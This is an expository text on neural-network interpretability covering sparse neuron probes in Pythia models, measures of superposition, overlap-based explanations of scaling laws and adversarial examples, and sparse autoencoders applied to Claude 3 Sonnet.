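To test whether a layer's activation vectors contain information about a property, such as whether a text is French, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. They don't need a complete list of the language model's features to do this. A probe limited to a few neurons can also show where the property is represented and whether the same neurons respond to anything else.

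### How a probe works

To build a probe for French, researchers run passages in several languages through the model, record the activation vectors and label each one as French or not. A linear probe learns an offset and a weight for each neuron, and classifies a passage as French if the weighted sum of the activations plus the offset is positive. The researchers then test the probe on new passages. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

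A probe that reads thousands of neurons can combine many weak clues, so we learn little from its success about where the model represents French. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore limited their probes to k neurons and varied k. When k is small, the probe has to rely on the most informative neurons and has less capacity to learn the property on its own. The study tested over 100 properties, including languages, parts of speech, two-word phrases and facts about people, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

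Choosing the best neurons is hard because there are so many combinations. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which form about 92 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues compared several selection methods. The simplest ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the property. The most thorough searches for a provably optimal set, but it often ran out of time.

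They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains 100 French passages, and a probe labels 120 passages as French, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.82.

| Method | Average F1, one neuron | Average F1, eight neurons | Running time |
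|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.3 seconds |
| Largest difference in averages | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.3 seconds |
| Search for the optimal set | 0.83 | 0.90 | 53 seconds |

These are averages over models and properties, using the best layer for each. The simple ranking does almost as well as the slow search. Eight random neurons also do fairly well, so a moderate score doesn't show that the probed neurons have a special role.

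Scores also depend on the choice of examples without the property. A probe for politicians trained only on politicians' names and random words may learn to detect people in general. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the random counterexamples to affect the score.

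### Three neurons for "social security"

Tokenizers split phrases such as "social security" into separate words, so a model has to combine them to represent the phrase's distinct meaning. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 such phrases. The probe for "social security" had to distinguish it from phrases that share only one of its words, such as "social media", so a neuron that detected only "social" or only "security" would do badly.

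For each phrase, the researchers found many neurons that passed this test almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers searched ten billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words that start with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would miss nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

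A later layer can still detect "social security" by adding up several of these neurons, provided that their other phrases differ. With made-up numbers:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A phrase that activates only A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A phrase that activates only B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A phrase that activates only C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

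In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. Each neuron responds more strongly to another phrase, but a threshold of 2.5 on the sum identifies "social security" every time. The codewords in the small network that computed 100 features with 50 neurons work on the same principle.

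Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because only one of them can end at any given token.

In four early layers of Pythia 1B, the 50 best neurons detected the phrases with higher F1 scores than the 50 best random axes. If the neuron axes had no special role, the random axes would have done just as well, so a rotation of the features is an unlikely explanation.

Each of the three neurons could instead detect some finer property, and "social security" could be the only phrase that has all three. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. If a model has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer, a probe needs all three to identify her, even though each neuron has a single meaning. They could rule out the simpler alternative that different neurons detect different subtypes by checking whether the neurons are active together. But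 as Shi and colleagues point out, that check can't rule out a combination of finer properties.

Gurnee and colleagues also did not show that any layer has more features than neurons, which superposition requires. They consider it obvious because text contains so many names, phrases and facts. GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than it has neurons, of which there are roughly five million. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't replace a count of the features. A model might represent many people as combinations of fewer properties, and whether each person is then a separate feature depends on how "feature" is defined.

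### Large weights and negative biases

The weights provide indirect evidence that early layers share more than later ones. Gurnee and colleagues consider n features that never occur together, with directions spaced evenly around a circle. A ReLU readout with a bias b recovers them exactly if the directions have length α, where

α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

As in the small storage networks, the bias cancels interference and longer directions compensate for the bias. As the circle becomes more crowded, both have to grow:

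| Features in two dimensions | Length of each direction | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −19 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

Large input weights combined with strongly negative biases could therefore be a sign of superposition. This combination was much more common in the early layers of all seven models, and the researchers infer that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

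This inference is weaker than the evidence from phrases. The calculation has one readout neuron for every feature, so it applies to neurons that read from a crowded residual stream, not to neurons that share features. Gurnee and colleagues expect the two to occur together, but acknowledge that something other than superposition could produce the same weights.

### Neurons that seem to have one job

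In the middle layers, the probes found neurons that respond to the general context of a passage. One responds to French text, and another to US Patent Office documents. A neuron in Pythia 1B responds to the word "return" only in Go code, although many other programming languages also use that word.

To test whether the model uses such a neuron, the researchers fixed its output at zero and measured how much the loss rose. In the smallest model, removing one French neuron increased the loss on French text by an average of 8% and hardly changed the loss on other languages. In the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, the increase on French was only 0.2%, or 40 times smaller. The larger model may use more neurons for French, or its other neurons may compensate for the missing one, but removing a single neuron can't distinguish the two.

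It makes sense for context features, such as whether a passage is French, to have their own neurons. Whether a passage is French affects the prediction of nearly every token in it, so interference from other features would make many predictions worse. The evidence for French also builds up gradually over many words, which makes it harder for this feature to share neurons than for one that detects a phrase that is either present or absent.

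It is almost impossible to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neurons also respond to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons ignore comments. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no random sample includes it. Several neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports turned out to respond to anything about the sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada in general.

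### What changes with model size

Larger models represent a property with fewer neurons on average, but this varies a lot between properties. Single neurons for programming languages and for facts about people were more accurate in larger models. Results for parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed with model size, and the smallest models needed the fewest neurons for some of the simplest properties of text, such as capitalisation.

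Gurnee and colleagues suggest that model size has two opposing effects on how many neurons a probe needs. A larger model learns rarer features and has room to give some of them their own neurons. It can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and emphasis in online posts. A probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the larger model, even though each of those neurons has a clearer meaning.

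All seven models come from the same family and learned from the same data, so these trends might not hold elsewhere.

### When a linear probe misses a feature

As the small examples showed for linear readouts, a low score for a linear probe doesn't prove that a layer lacks the feature, even though the probe applies a threshold. Suppose a layer has a single neuron, whose value h is 1 for French text, 2 for Italian text and 0 for any other text. A linear probe can only set one threshold, so it either misses French or mistakes other text for French. A nonlinear readout, ReLU(h) − 2·ReLU(h − 1), gives 1 for French and 0 otherwise. Prieto and colleagues use the term "non-linear superposition" for features with overlapping directions that only a nonlinear readout can recover accurately.

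Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that researchers often confuse features that a layer represents linearly with features that a linear probe can read. They estimate that if 100 of a million features are present at a time, recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. By these estimates, a typical layer with 4,096 dimensions has enough for nonlinear recovery but too few for linear recovery.

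These estimates ignore constant factors, and the one for linear recovery is for the worst case. On typical text, with random directions, the interference in a probe's reading is about √(100/4,096), or 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. That is small enough to detect the feature reliably, but the score depends on the threshold and the test data. In a million tokens, of which 100 contain the feature:

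| Threshold | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | about 690 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 97 | about 4 | 96% |

The threshold of 0.5 would look nearly perfect on a test set in which half the examples contain the feature, but it looks useless on ordinary text, even though the layer represents the feature equally well in both cases.

Linear probes can also fail on new combinations of features. With the three directions at 120° in a plane, suppose a probe for feature 1 is trained on two kinds of input, one with features 1 and 2 and the other with features 2 and 3. The line that separates these two activation vectors by the widest margin passes through the vector for features 1 and 3 together, so the probe can't classify that combination, although a different line would classify all three correctly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues find that a probe with perfect results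 on familiar combinations can fail on new ones for this reason.

Sometimes a linear probe fails because researchers tested for the wrong property. Gurnee and colleagues describe a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes couldn't read from its activations whether a square held a black or white piece, while nonlinear ones could. A later study found that the model does represent the board linearly, but by whether each piece belongs to the current player or the opponent.

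A nonlinear probe doesn't establish whether a model represents a property either, because the probe may compute the property itself. A probe as powerful as GPT-3 could detect almost anything from the raw tokens, whether or not the model under study represents it.

### Readable but not used

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe detects. Shi and colleagues note that linear probes can detect many properties even in networks with random weights, as with the ANDs in an untrained layer.

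Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a feature. A probe can support only the two weakest, which are that an activation vector contains information about the feature and that a certain type of readout can recover it accurately. The next two claims, that a method has found the feature's actual direction and that a reconstruction of the activation vector preserves the model's behaviour, require other tests. The two most demanding claims are that changing the feature changes behaviour in the way the explanation requires, and that the explanation correctly predicts the results of new experiments.

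Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that indicate a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person is alive, but removing individual neurons barely affected the model's answers to questions about these facts. The model may have determined the fact earlier, so that these neurons only respond to it, or other neurons may carry the same information.

They also looked for a neuron that detects false statements and didn't find one. Accuracy kept rising as they allowed the probe more neurons, and reached 90% with about 1,024. They suspect the probe learned to detect surprising endings, which are common in false statements, instead of falsehood.

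Solinsky and Pakhomov studied the gap in more detail for grammatical number, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. In Pythia-70M, they found more features that distinguish plural nouns from singular ones than features that affect the verb. A probe could use any of the features in the first group to detect plurals, but changing some of them doesn't affect whether the model continues with "is" or "are".

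They also found the opposite problem, a feature that affects the verb when researchers change it but that the model doesn't normally use to make the verb agree with its subject. Raising the feature at the end of phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" strongly promoted plural verbs. The next verb should agree with "athlete", but the feature normally tracked the number of "managers", so it can't be how the model produces this agreement. Researchers therefore have to check when a feature is normally active as well as what happens when they change it.

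### Neuron studies in newer models

Studies from 2026 confirm parts of this picture in models with up to 8 billion parameters, slightly larger than the largest Pythia model in the 2023 study. They most clearly confirm that single neurons can have a specific and important role. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues also traced how this model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital.

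They then scaled each group's activations up or down. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons represent Texas. Scaling the group for the general idea of a state didn't change the top answer at any strength they tried, so that group's role remains unclear, even though its description matched the task.

By changing the strength of one neuron, Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of 50 questions. Removing the French neuron from Pythia 6.9B had a tiny effect, but the two results are compatible. Arora and colleagues chose the most influential neuron in its group for one narrow type of question, whereas the French test measured the average loss over all kinds of French text. They tested their neuron only on questions about capitals, so the result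 doesn't show that it has only one meaning.

The work on grammatical number gives some support to the idea that larger models use fewer features for the same job. Solinsky and Pakhomov searched each model's input word vectors for features that affect the choice of verb. They found eight in Pythia-70M, three in Gemma 2 2B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. They then set the strongest feature of a singular noun to its value for the plural. This moved Llama's preference between singular and plural verbs 67% to 96% of the way to the preference it has when the subject is plural, but moved Pythia's only 19% to 26% of the way.

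Pythia's features also divide plural nouns by meaning, with one mostly for people and another mostly for objects. The larger models rely more on one general plural feature, which is the opposite of the splitting Gurnee and colleagues described for capital letters. However, the three models differ in design and training as well as size, and the number of candidate features was different for each.

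The evidence is weaker for a contrast between crowded early layers and dedicated middle ones. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to count the meanings of individual neurons. One agent describes the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, another breaks the description into simple conditions, and a third groups similar conditions. The number of groups is taken as the neuron's number of meanings.

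| Model | Average meanings per neuron, from early to late layers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1, 5.5, 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3, 2.4, 2.3, 2.4 |

The averages hardly change with depth, but the middle layers could still contain a few dedicated neurons, since Gurnee and colleagues searched for the best neuron for each property and didn't claim that most neurons were like it. The shared neurons they found in early layers also respond to far more than five phrases, and a method based on the strongest activations is likely to miss this.

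The counts are hard to interpret. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons could be assigned three groups, although all three are cutlery. Strong activations can also suggest patterns that aren't there, as they did for random directions in BERT. After several rounds of refinement, the activations predicted from the descriptions had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.66 with the real ones, so much of what these neurons do remains unexplained. Liu and colleagues provide further evidence that neurons in newer models respond to several things, but they don't test whether groups of neurons jointly identify a feature, as the three neurons for "social security" do.

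## Measuring overlap in trained networks

The three neurons for "social security" show that some codes overlap, but not how much overlap a whole layer contains. Researchers have tried to measure that amount with a single number. They have also tested two expected effects of strong overlap: a model's loss should fall in inverse proportion to its width, and small, carefully chosen changes to an input should be able to mislead the model.

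### Counting features without a list

In a small network, researchers know the feature directions and can measure overlap directly. Shi and colleagues propose the packing degree, the largest number of overlapping features that a given type of readout can recover to a chosen accuracy, divided by the layer's width. Two sparse features that share one dimension in opposite directions have a packing degree of 2 if the readout can be nonlinear. If the readout must be linear and explain more than half of each feature's variance, the packing degree is 0. The amount of overlap therefore depends on the readout, even when the features are fully known.

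A feature's measured dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it uses, also depends on details of the formula. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that this value can be 1 even if the feature's direction has almost no length. In its example, two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third, with direction (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), has a dimensionality of about 1. But Elhage and colleagues' definition scales the feature's own direction to length 1 in the denominator, and the paper's formula omits this step. With it, the third feature's dimensionality is about 2 × 10⁻¹², as it should be for a dropped feature.

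A language model's feature directions are unknown, so Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder instead. They run many inputs through the model and add up how strongly each learned direction is active. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total, the measure is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, F = e^H, ψ = F/m

They call F the number of effective features, and ψ is the number of effective features per neuron. For a layer with two neurons and an autoencoder with four directions:

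| Shares of total activation | F | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 3.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

### Does entropy count neurons?

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the minimum number of neurons that could represent the features without interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem is about code length, and e^H is the perplexity of a series of symbols, so the theorem gives no way to convert a number of symbols into a number of neurons.

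Superposition can occur even when ψ is below 1 and the layer seems to have room to spare. In the last row of the table, ψ is 0.59, but two neurons have only two perpendicular directions, so the four features must overlap however rare three of them are.

If ψ is above 1, the layer must use more directions than it has neurons, because F can't exceed the number of directions in use. Some of those directions must therefore overlap, which is evidence of superposition if the learned directions are real features of the network. A ψ above 1 doesn't show that the layer loses information, although Bereska and colleagues define superposition as lossy compression. For example, two equally active features that never occur together can share one neuron with opposite signs. ψ is then 2, but a ReLU readout recovers both features exactly.

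Entropy is one of several ways to compute an effective number. Ecologists use the same family of formulas to count species. For the shares in the second row, counting the directions in use gives 4, entropy gives 3.36, and the participation ratio gives 2.9. The results differ because the formulas give different weights to rare features. Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio to count the features that a small network stores.

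### Checking the measure

To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 small storage networks, each with 20 features and five neurons, at different levels of sparsity. They computed reference values from the networks' weights, then estimated the same quantity from sparse autoencoders trained on the activations. The estimates and reference values had a correlation of 0.94. This shows that the measure can rank networks by overlap when the true features are simple and few, but the counts themselves could still be wrong, since a measure that always gave half the true number would have a correlation of 1.

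The estimated number of features, F, also depends on the autoencoder. In a network with 64 neurons, the researchers varied the number of learned directions from half the number of neurons to 16 times as many. With a moderate penalty on activity, F levelled off as they added directions. With a weak penalty, F kept growing, which they attribute to the autoencoder splitting single features into finer ones. A very strong penalty suppressed the features altogether. They could tell which setting was reasonable because they knew roughly how many features the task could require, which nobody knows for a language model. They recommend comparing networks put through the same procedure and not treating F as a literal count.

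Dropout reduced F by up to half, with the sharpest reduction in narrow networks. This fits Marshall and Kirchner's argument that dropout makes a network store features redundantly, which leaves room for fewer of them.

Another test used transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks in which most features are active on every input. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions in these models, ψ rose to about 1 and stopped there. Reducing the number further made the models fail. This result matches the theory's prediction for features that aren't sparse and is probably the best evidence that F tracks a real limit.

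They also measured F during grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to solve new ones. The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise, as if it had replaced many memorised cases with a more compact method. The experiment used a single random seed.

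In the language model Pythia-70M, they measured F for the outputs of every layer. MLP outputs had the most effective features and attention outputs the fewest. F rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and rose again before a final drop, which loosely fits the inference by Gurnee and colleagues that early layers share more. F peaked in the second layer's MLP, but the paper gives two values for the peak, 5,600 and 10,000. The output has 512 dimensions, so ψ is about 11 or 20. Either value would mean heavy overlap if most of the learned directions are real features. But these 512 dimensions are what the MLP adds to the residual stream, not its neurons, so we can infer little from this about how polysemantic the neurons are.

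### Why loss might fall as one over width

Overlap could also help explain why larger language models have lower losses. Liu, Liu and Gore studied this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), using the storage network of Elhage and colleagues with up to 10,240 features that occurred at different frequencies.

Liu and colleagues start with an input that contains only feature j, at strength v. If each feature's direction wᵢ has length 1, the reading for another feature i should be zero but is v(wᵢ·wⱼ), so its squared error is v²(wᵢ·wⱼ)². When features greatly outnumber the layer's m dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be much smaller than 1/m, the limit behind the Welch bound, and well-spread directions come close to it. This limit is about 0.001 in a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 0.0005 in one with 2,000, so doubling the width halves the error from interference.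 The bias and ReLU remove part of this error, but Liu and colleagues argue that neither changes how it depends on width.

Language models train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. In this loss, an overlap x between two tokens' output vectors changes a term e^x, which is about 1 + x + x²/2 when x is small. Positive and negative overlaps largely cancel in the x term, and the remainder depends on which tokens can follow the same text, not on the width m. The x² term doesn't cancel, so its contribution to the loss should also fall as 1/m.

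To test the argument, the researchers used weight decay to change the amount of overlap without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the feature directions, and with enough of it the network stores only about m features and drops the rest. Negative weight decay pushes every direction towards length 1, so the network stores all the features and they have to overlap.

When features overlapped little, the loss came almost entirely from the dropped features, so it depended on how common those were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss should fall roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%.

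With strong overlap, the result was much less sensitive to the data. The researchers fitted the loss to a power of 1/m for three patterns of feature frequency. The exponent was 1.01 for an exponential decline, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a linear decline. The exponent rose above 1 when a few features were far more common than the rest (α above about 1.5). At the same width, networks with more overlap also had lower loss.

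Guo and colleagues later found that the loss falls as 1/m only once the layer is wide enough to store every feature. In narrower layers, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and the total hardly changes with width. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the loss grew in proportion to the number of features present at once, but Guo and colleagues found that it grows almost with the square of that number in wide layers with many features present.

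The exact exponent may also depend on the set-up. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) found an exponent of 1.30 in a different small network and describes this scaling as roughly inverse to width. At that exponent, however, doubling the width reduces the loss by 59%, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1.

### The fit to language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and studied only the output layer, a matrix with one vector for each token. All the token vectors had substantial lengths, and their average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line.

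They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^α + L₀

Here α is the exponent of the width, not of the feature frequencies. The fit used the same C and α for all models, but L₀ could differ for each combination of model family and text collection, for 18 fitted numbers in total. It gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, the estimate was 0.88 ± 0.06, inferred from published results on loss and model size.

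Both exponents are close to 1, but this is weaker support for the theory than it may seem. Tokens outnumber dimensions because developers choose a vocabulary of 50,000 or more, so some overlap in the output layer is inevitable. We can't infer from it whether the network has learned more features than its inner layers have dimensions. The small networks also needed an unusual form of weight decay to produce strong overlap reliably. Language models show strong overlap without it, and Liu and colleagues don't know why.

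Other mechanisms could produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues mention a model in which neurons do the same job with independent noise, so that averaging over more of them reduces the error as 1/m, although they think it applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. Wider language models also tend to have more layers. In a follow-up, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, split the loss into four parts:

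L = a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + L₀

where τ measures the amount of training and ℓ is the number of layers. They attribute the b/m term to overlap and the c/ℓ term to layers averaging out each other's errors. If depth grows in proportion to width, the two terms have the same shape. This is the case in a family of models called Farseer, and Liu and Gore note that its data can't separate them.

The Chinchilla models vary more in shape, and the formula fits them well. The formula implies that, at the best balance of model size and training data, the width term accounts for a third of the loss that scaling could remove. But the main fits fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients. Liu and Gore call the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive than the evidence on training time.

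A better test is to vary width while keeping the number of parameters fixed. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) did this with 152 language models of different shapes. It measured overlap through gradients, which show how strongly and in which directions the output responds to changes in the input. Between 10 and 50 million parameters, a range of shapes had both low loss and a low value of this measure. The measure also depends on the size of the responses, so the result doesn't isolate overlap. It is also only a correlation.

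Shi and colleagues conclude that the matching exponents are a reason to test whether interference predicts changes in loss, but that they don't establish the mechanism. If the theory is right, training methods that encourage overlap should let smaller models match larger ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this effect may explain the good results of nGPT, an architecture that keeps its vectors at length 1.

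### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a network to make a mistake, such as an image with a few altered pixels that a person wouldn't notice. Overlap between features is one possible explanation. Suppose a feature's reading overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features. Raising each of those 100 features by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading, although the feature itself hasn't changed. Ordinary inputs rarely produce so many small effects in the same direction, but an attacker can choose changes that do.

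Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as overlap increased. They hesitated to extend this result to real networks because adversarial examples have other good explanations that don't involve superposition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a stronger attack. Vulnerability again rose with overlap, except for a clear dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis then trained the networks partly on adversarial examples, which made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. However, the networks were often more robust than expected from that number, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as how many there are.

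For real networks, Gorton and Lewis had to rely on indirect evidence. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoders reconstructed its activations, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't think of another explanation, but a robust classifier might ignore fine details of an image and so have simpler activations. They also found that images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as clean images did. Interference could explain the increase, but so could the way an autoencoder reacts to unfamiliar activations.

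Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided autoencoders by studying the last layer of a classifier, where each class has a known direction. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network has to pick the class with the most. If the input enters the layer through a matrix W, the most effective small change for turning class j into class k is proportional to

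Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The attacks that a standard search found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

Similar patterns of overlap can also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks with different starting weights develop these similar patterns when their data is correlated. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, compared with 98% when the correlations were strongest.

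In image classifiers, the role of overlap depended on how crowded the last layer was. Stevinson and colleagues compared an attack's actual effect on each uninvolved class with the effect predicted from the overlaps. For ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 in two dimensions but only 0.16 in ten. So overlap between classes explains little about attacks on a classifier with enough dimensions, though features in earlier layers could still interfere. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

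When they increased weight decay, their classifier with 384 dimensions used only six to ten of them, so it behaved like a crowded one. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, weight decay instead reduced overlap. The results differ because a storage network can respond to weight decay by dropping features, while a classifier has to keep all ten classes and can only fit them into fewer dimensions.

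Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise or lower F in several types of image classifier, which is the hardest result for a simple version of the theory to explain. If overlap causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce overlap, as it did in the small networks. With two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it often lowered F, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain effective features, and in a ResNet-18 the early layers lost some while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The researchers suggest that networks add features for defence when they have spare capacity and have to drop some when they don't.

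This rules out the idea that robust networks always have fewer effective features. Interference could still cause adversarial examples, because F depends only on how evenly a network uses its learned directions, not on the angles between them. A network could gain features and still reduce the overlaps that an attacker can exploit. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the overlap in a real network, leave everything else the same and see whether the network became easier to attack, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do.

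## Recovering separate features from shared neurons

If features share neurons, labelling the neurons one at a time can't explain what a layer represents. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, no single neuron corresponds to Arabic script, so a list of labels for all 512 neurons would not include it.

Deleting neurons to remove one concept has a similar problem. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this in GPT-2 with words that have two meanings. They replaced the activations of selected neurons with average values and measured how much worse the model predicted sentences with each meaning. For "match", removing neurons that respond about equally to both meanings damaged both about equally. Removing neurons that respond very differently to the two meanings did more selective damage. In a test with 53 words, removing the neurons for one meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences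 with that meaning and by 0.10 on the others. But fewer than 1% of the neurons were this selective. Deletion can also have too little effect, as with the French neuron in Pythia 6.9B.

Researchers therefore look for feature directions instead of labelling neurons. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a language model's activation vectors from a few directions each. The procedure has five steps:

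1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector h for every token at one layer.
2. Compute a longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Uh + b). Shi and colleagues call the entries of this list latents, to avoid assuming that they match the model's own features.
3. Rebuild the activation vector as a sum of learned directions, ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + c.
4. Adjust U, b, c and the directions D to minimise the loss |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ|Dᵢ|.
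5. Collect the texts that activate each latent most strongly, and have a person or a language model describe what they share.

The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, so that only a few latents are active at once. The second part includes the length |Dᵢ| because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the latents small and the directions long.

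The penalty favours the true directions over others that reconstruct equally well, as the example of three directions at 120° in a plane shows. Suppose one feature is present at a time, with strength 1. An autoencoder that has learned the three true directions rebuilds every vector exactly with one active latent, at a penalty of λ. An autoencoder with four latents, pointing both ways along the two neuron axes, also rebuilds every vector exactly. But it needs two active latents, with values of 0.5 and 0.87, for each of two features, so its average penalty across the three is 1.24λ.

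The penalty also makes latents too small. If a single latent should equal 1, training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent is 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs avoid this. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents for each token, BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

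All of these designs assume that features are directions, that each feature needs only one direction, since a latent is a single number, and that few features are present at once. They also assume that the features are identifiable, meaning that the true directions fit the activations better than any other set. If two sets fit equally well, the autoencoder can't distinguish the one the model uses. An autoencoder trained on one layer also can't show how a feature develops over several.

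### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The largest early test was on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

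Many of the live latents had a clear meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code, such as a division by zero or a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

The latents were also distinct from neurons. In a random sample of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

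To test whether the model uses these directions, Templeton and colleagues fixed a latent at an unusual value while the model ran. Setting the bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting the code-error latent to a high value made the model produce an error message for correct code. Given faulty code, a strongly negative value made it print the result the code would have given without the bug. These examples show that a direction can influence behaviour in the expected way. However, the researchers chose the examples and strengths by hand, so we can't tell from them how often such an intervention works.

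The autoencoders also missed many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how common it was. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was roughly one over the number of live latents, or about once in 12 million tokens for an autoencoder with 12 million live latents. An autoencoder would need about a billion live latents to have the same chance of representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

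Several broader latents can together identify a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City, but someone looking for a New York City latent wouldn't find one. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model has, and that finding the rest with current methods would take much more computation than training the model itself.

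### Splitting and absorption

A larger autoencoder often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco became two in the medium autoencoder and eleven in the largest. This splitting could mean that the model has eleven features related to San Francisco, or it could be a product of the autoencoder's training loss.

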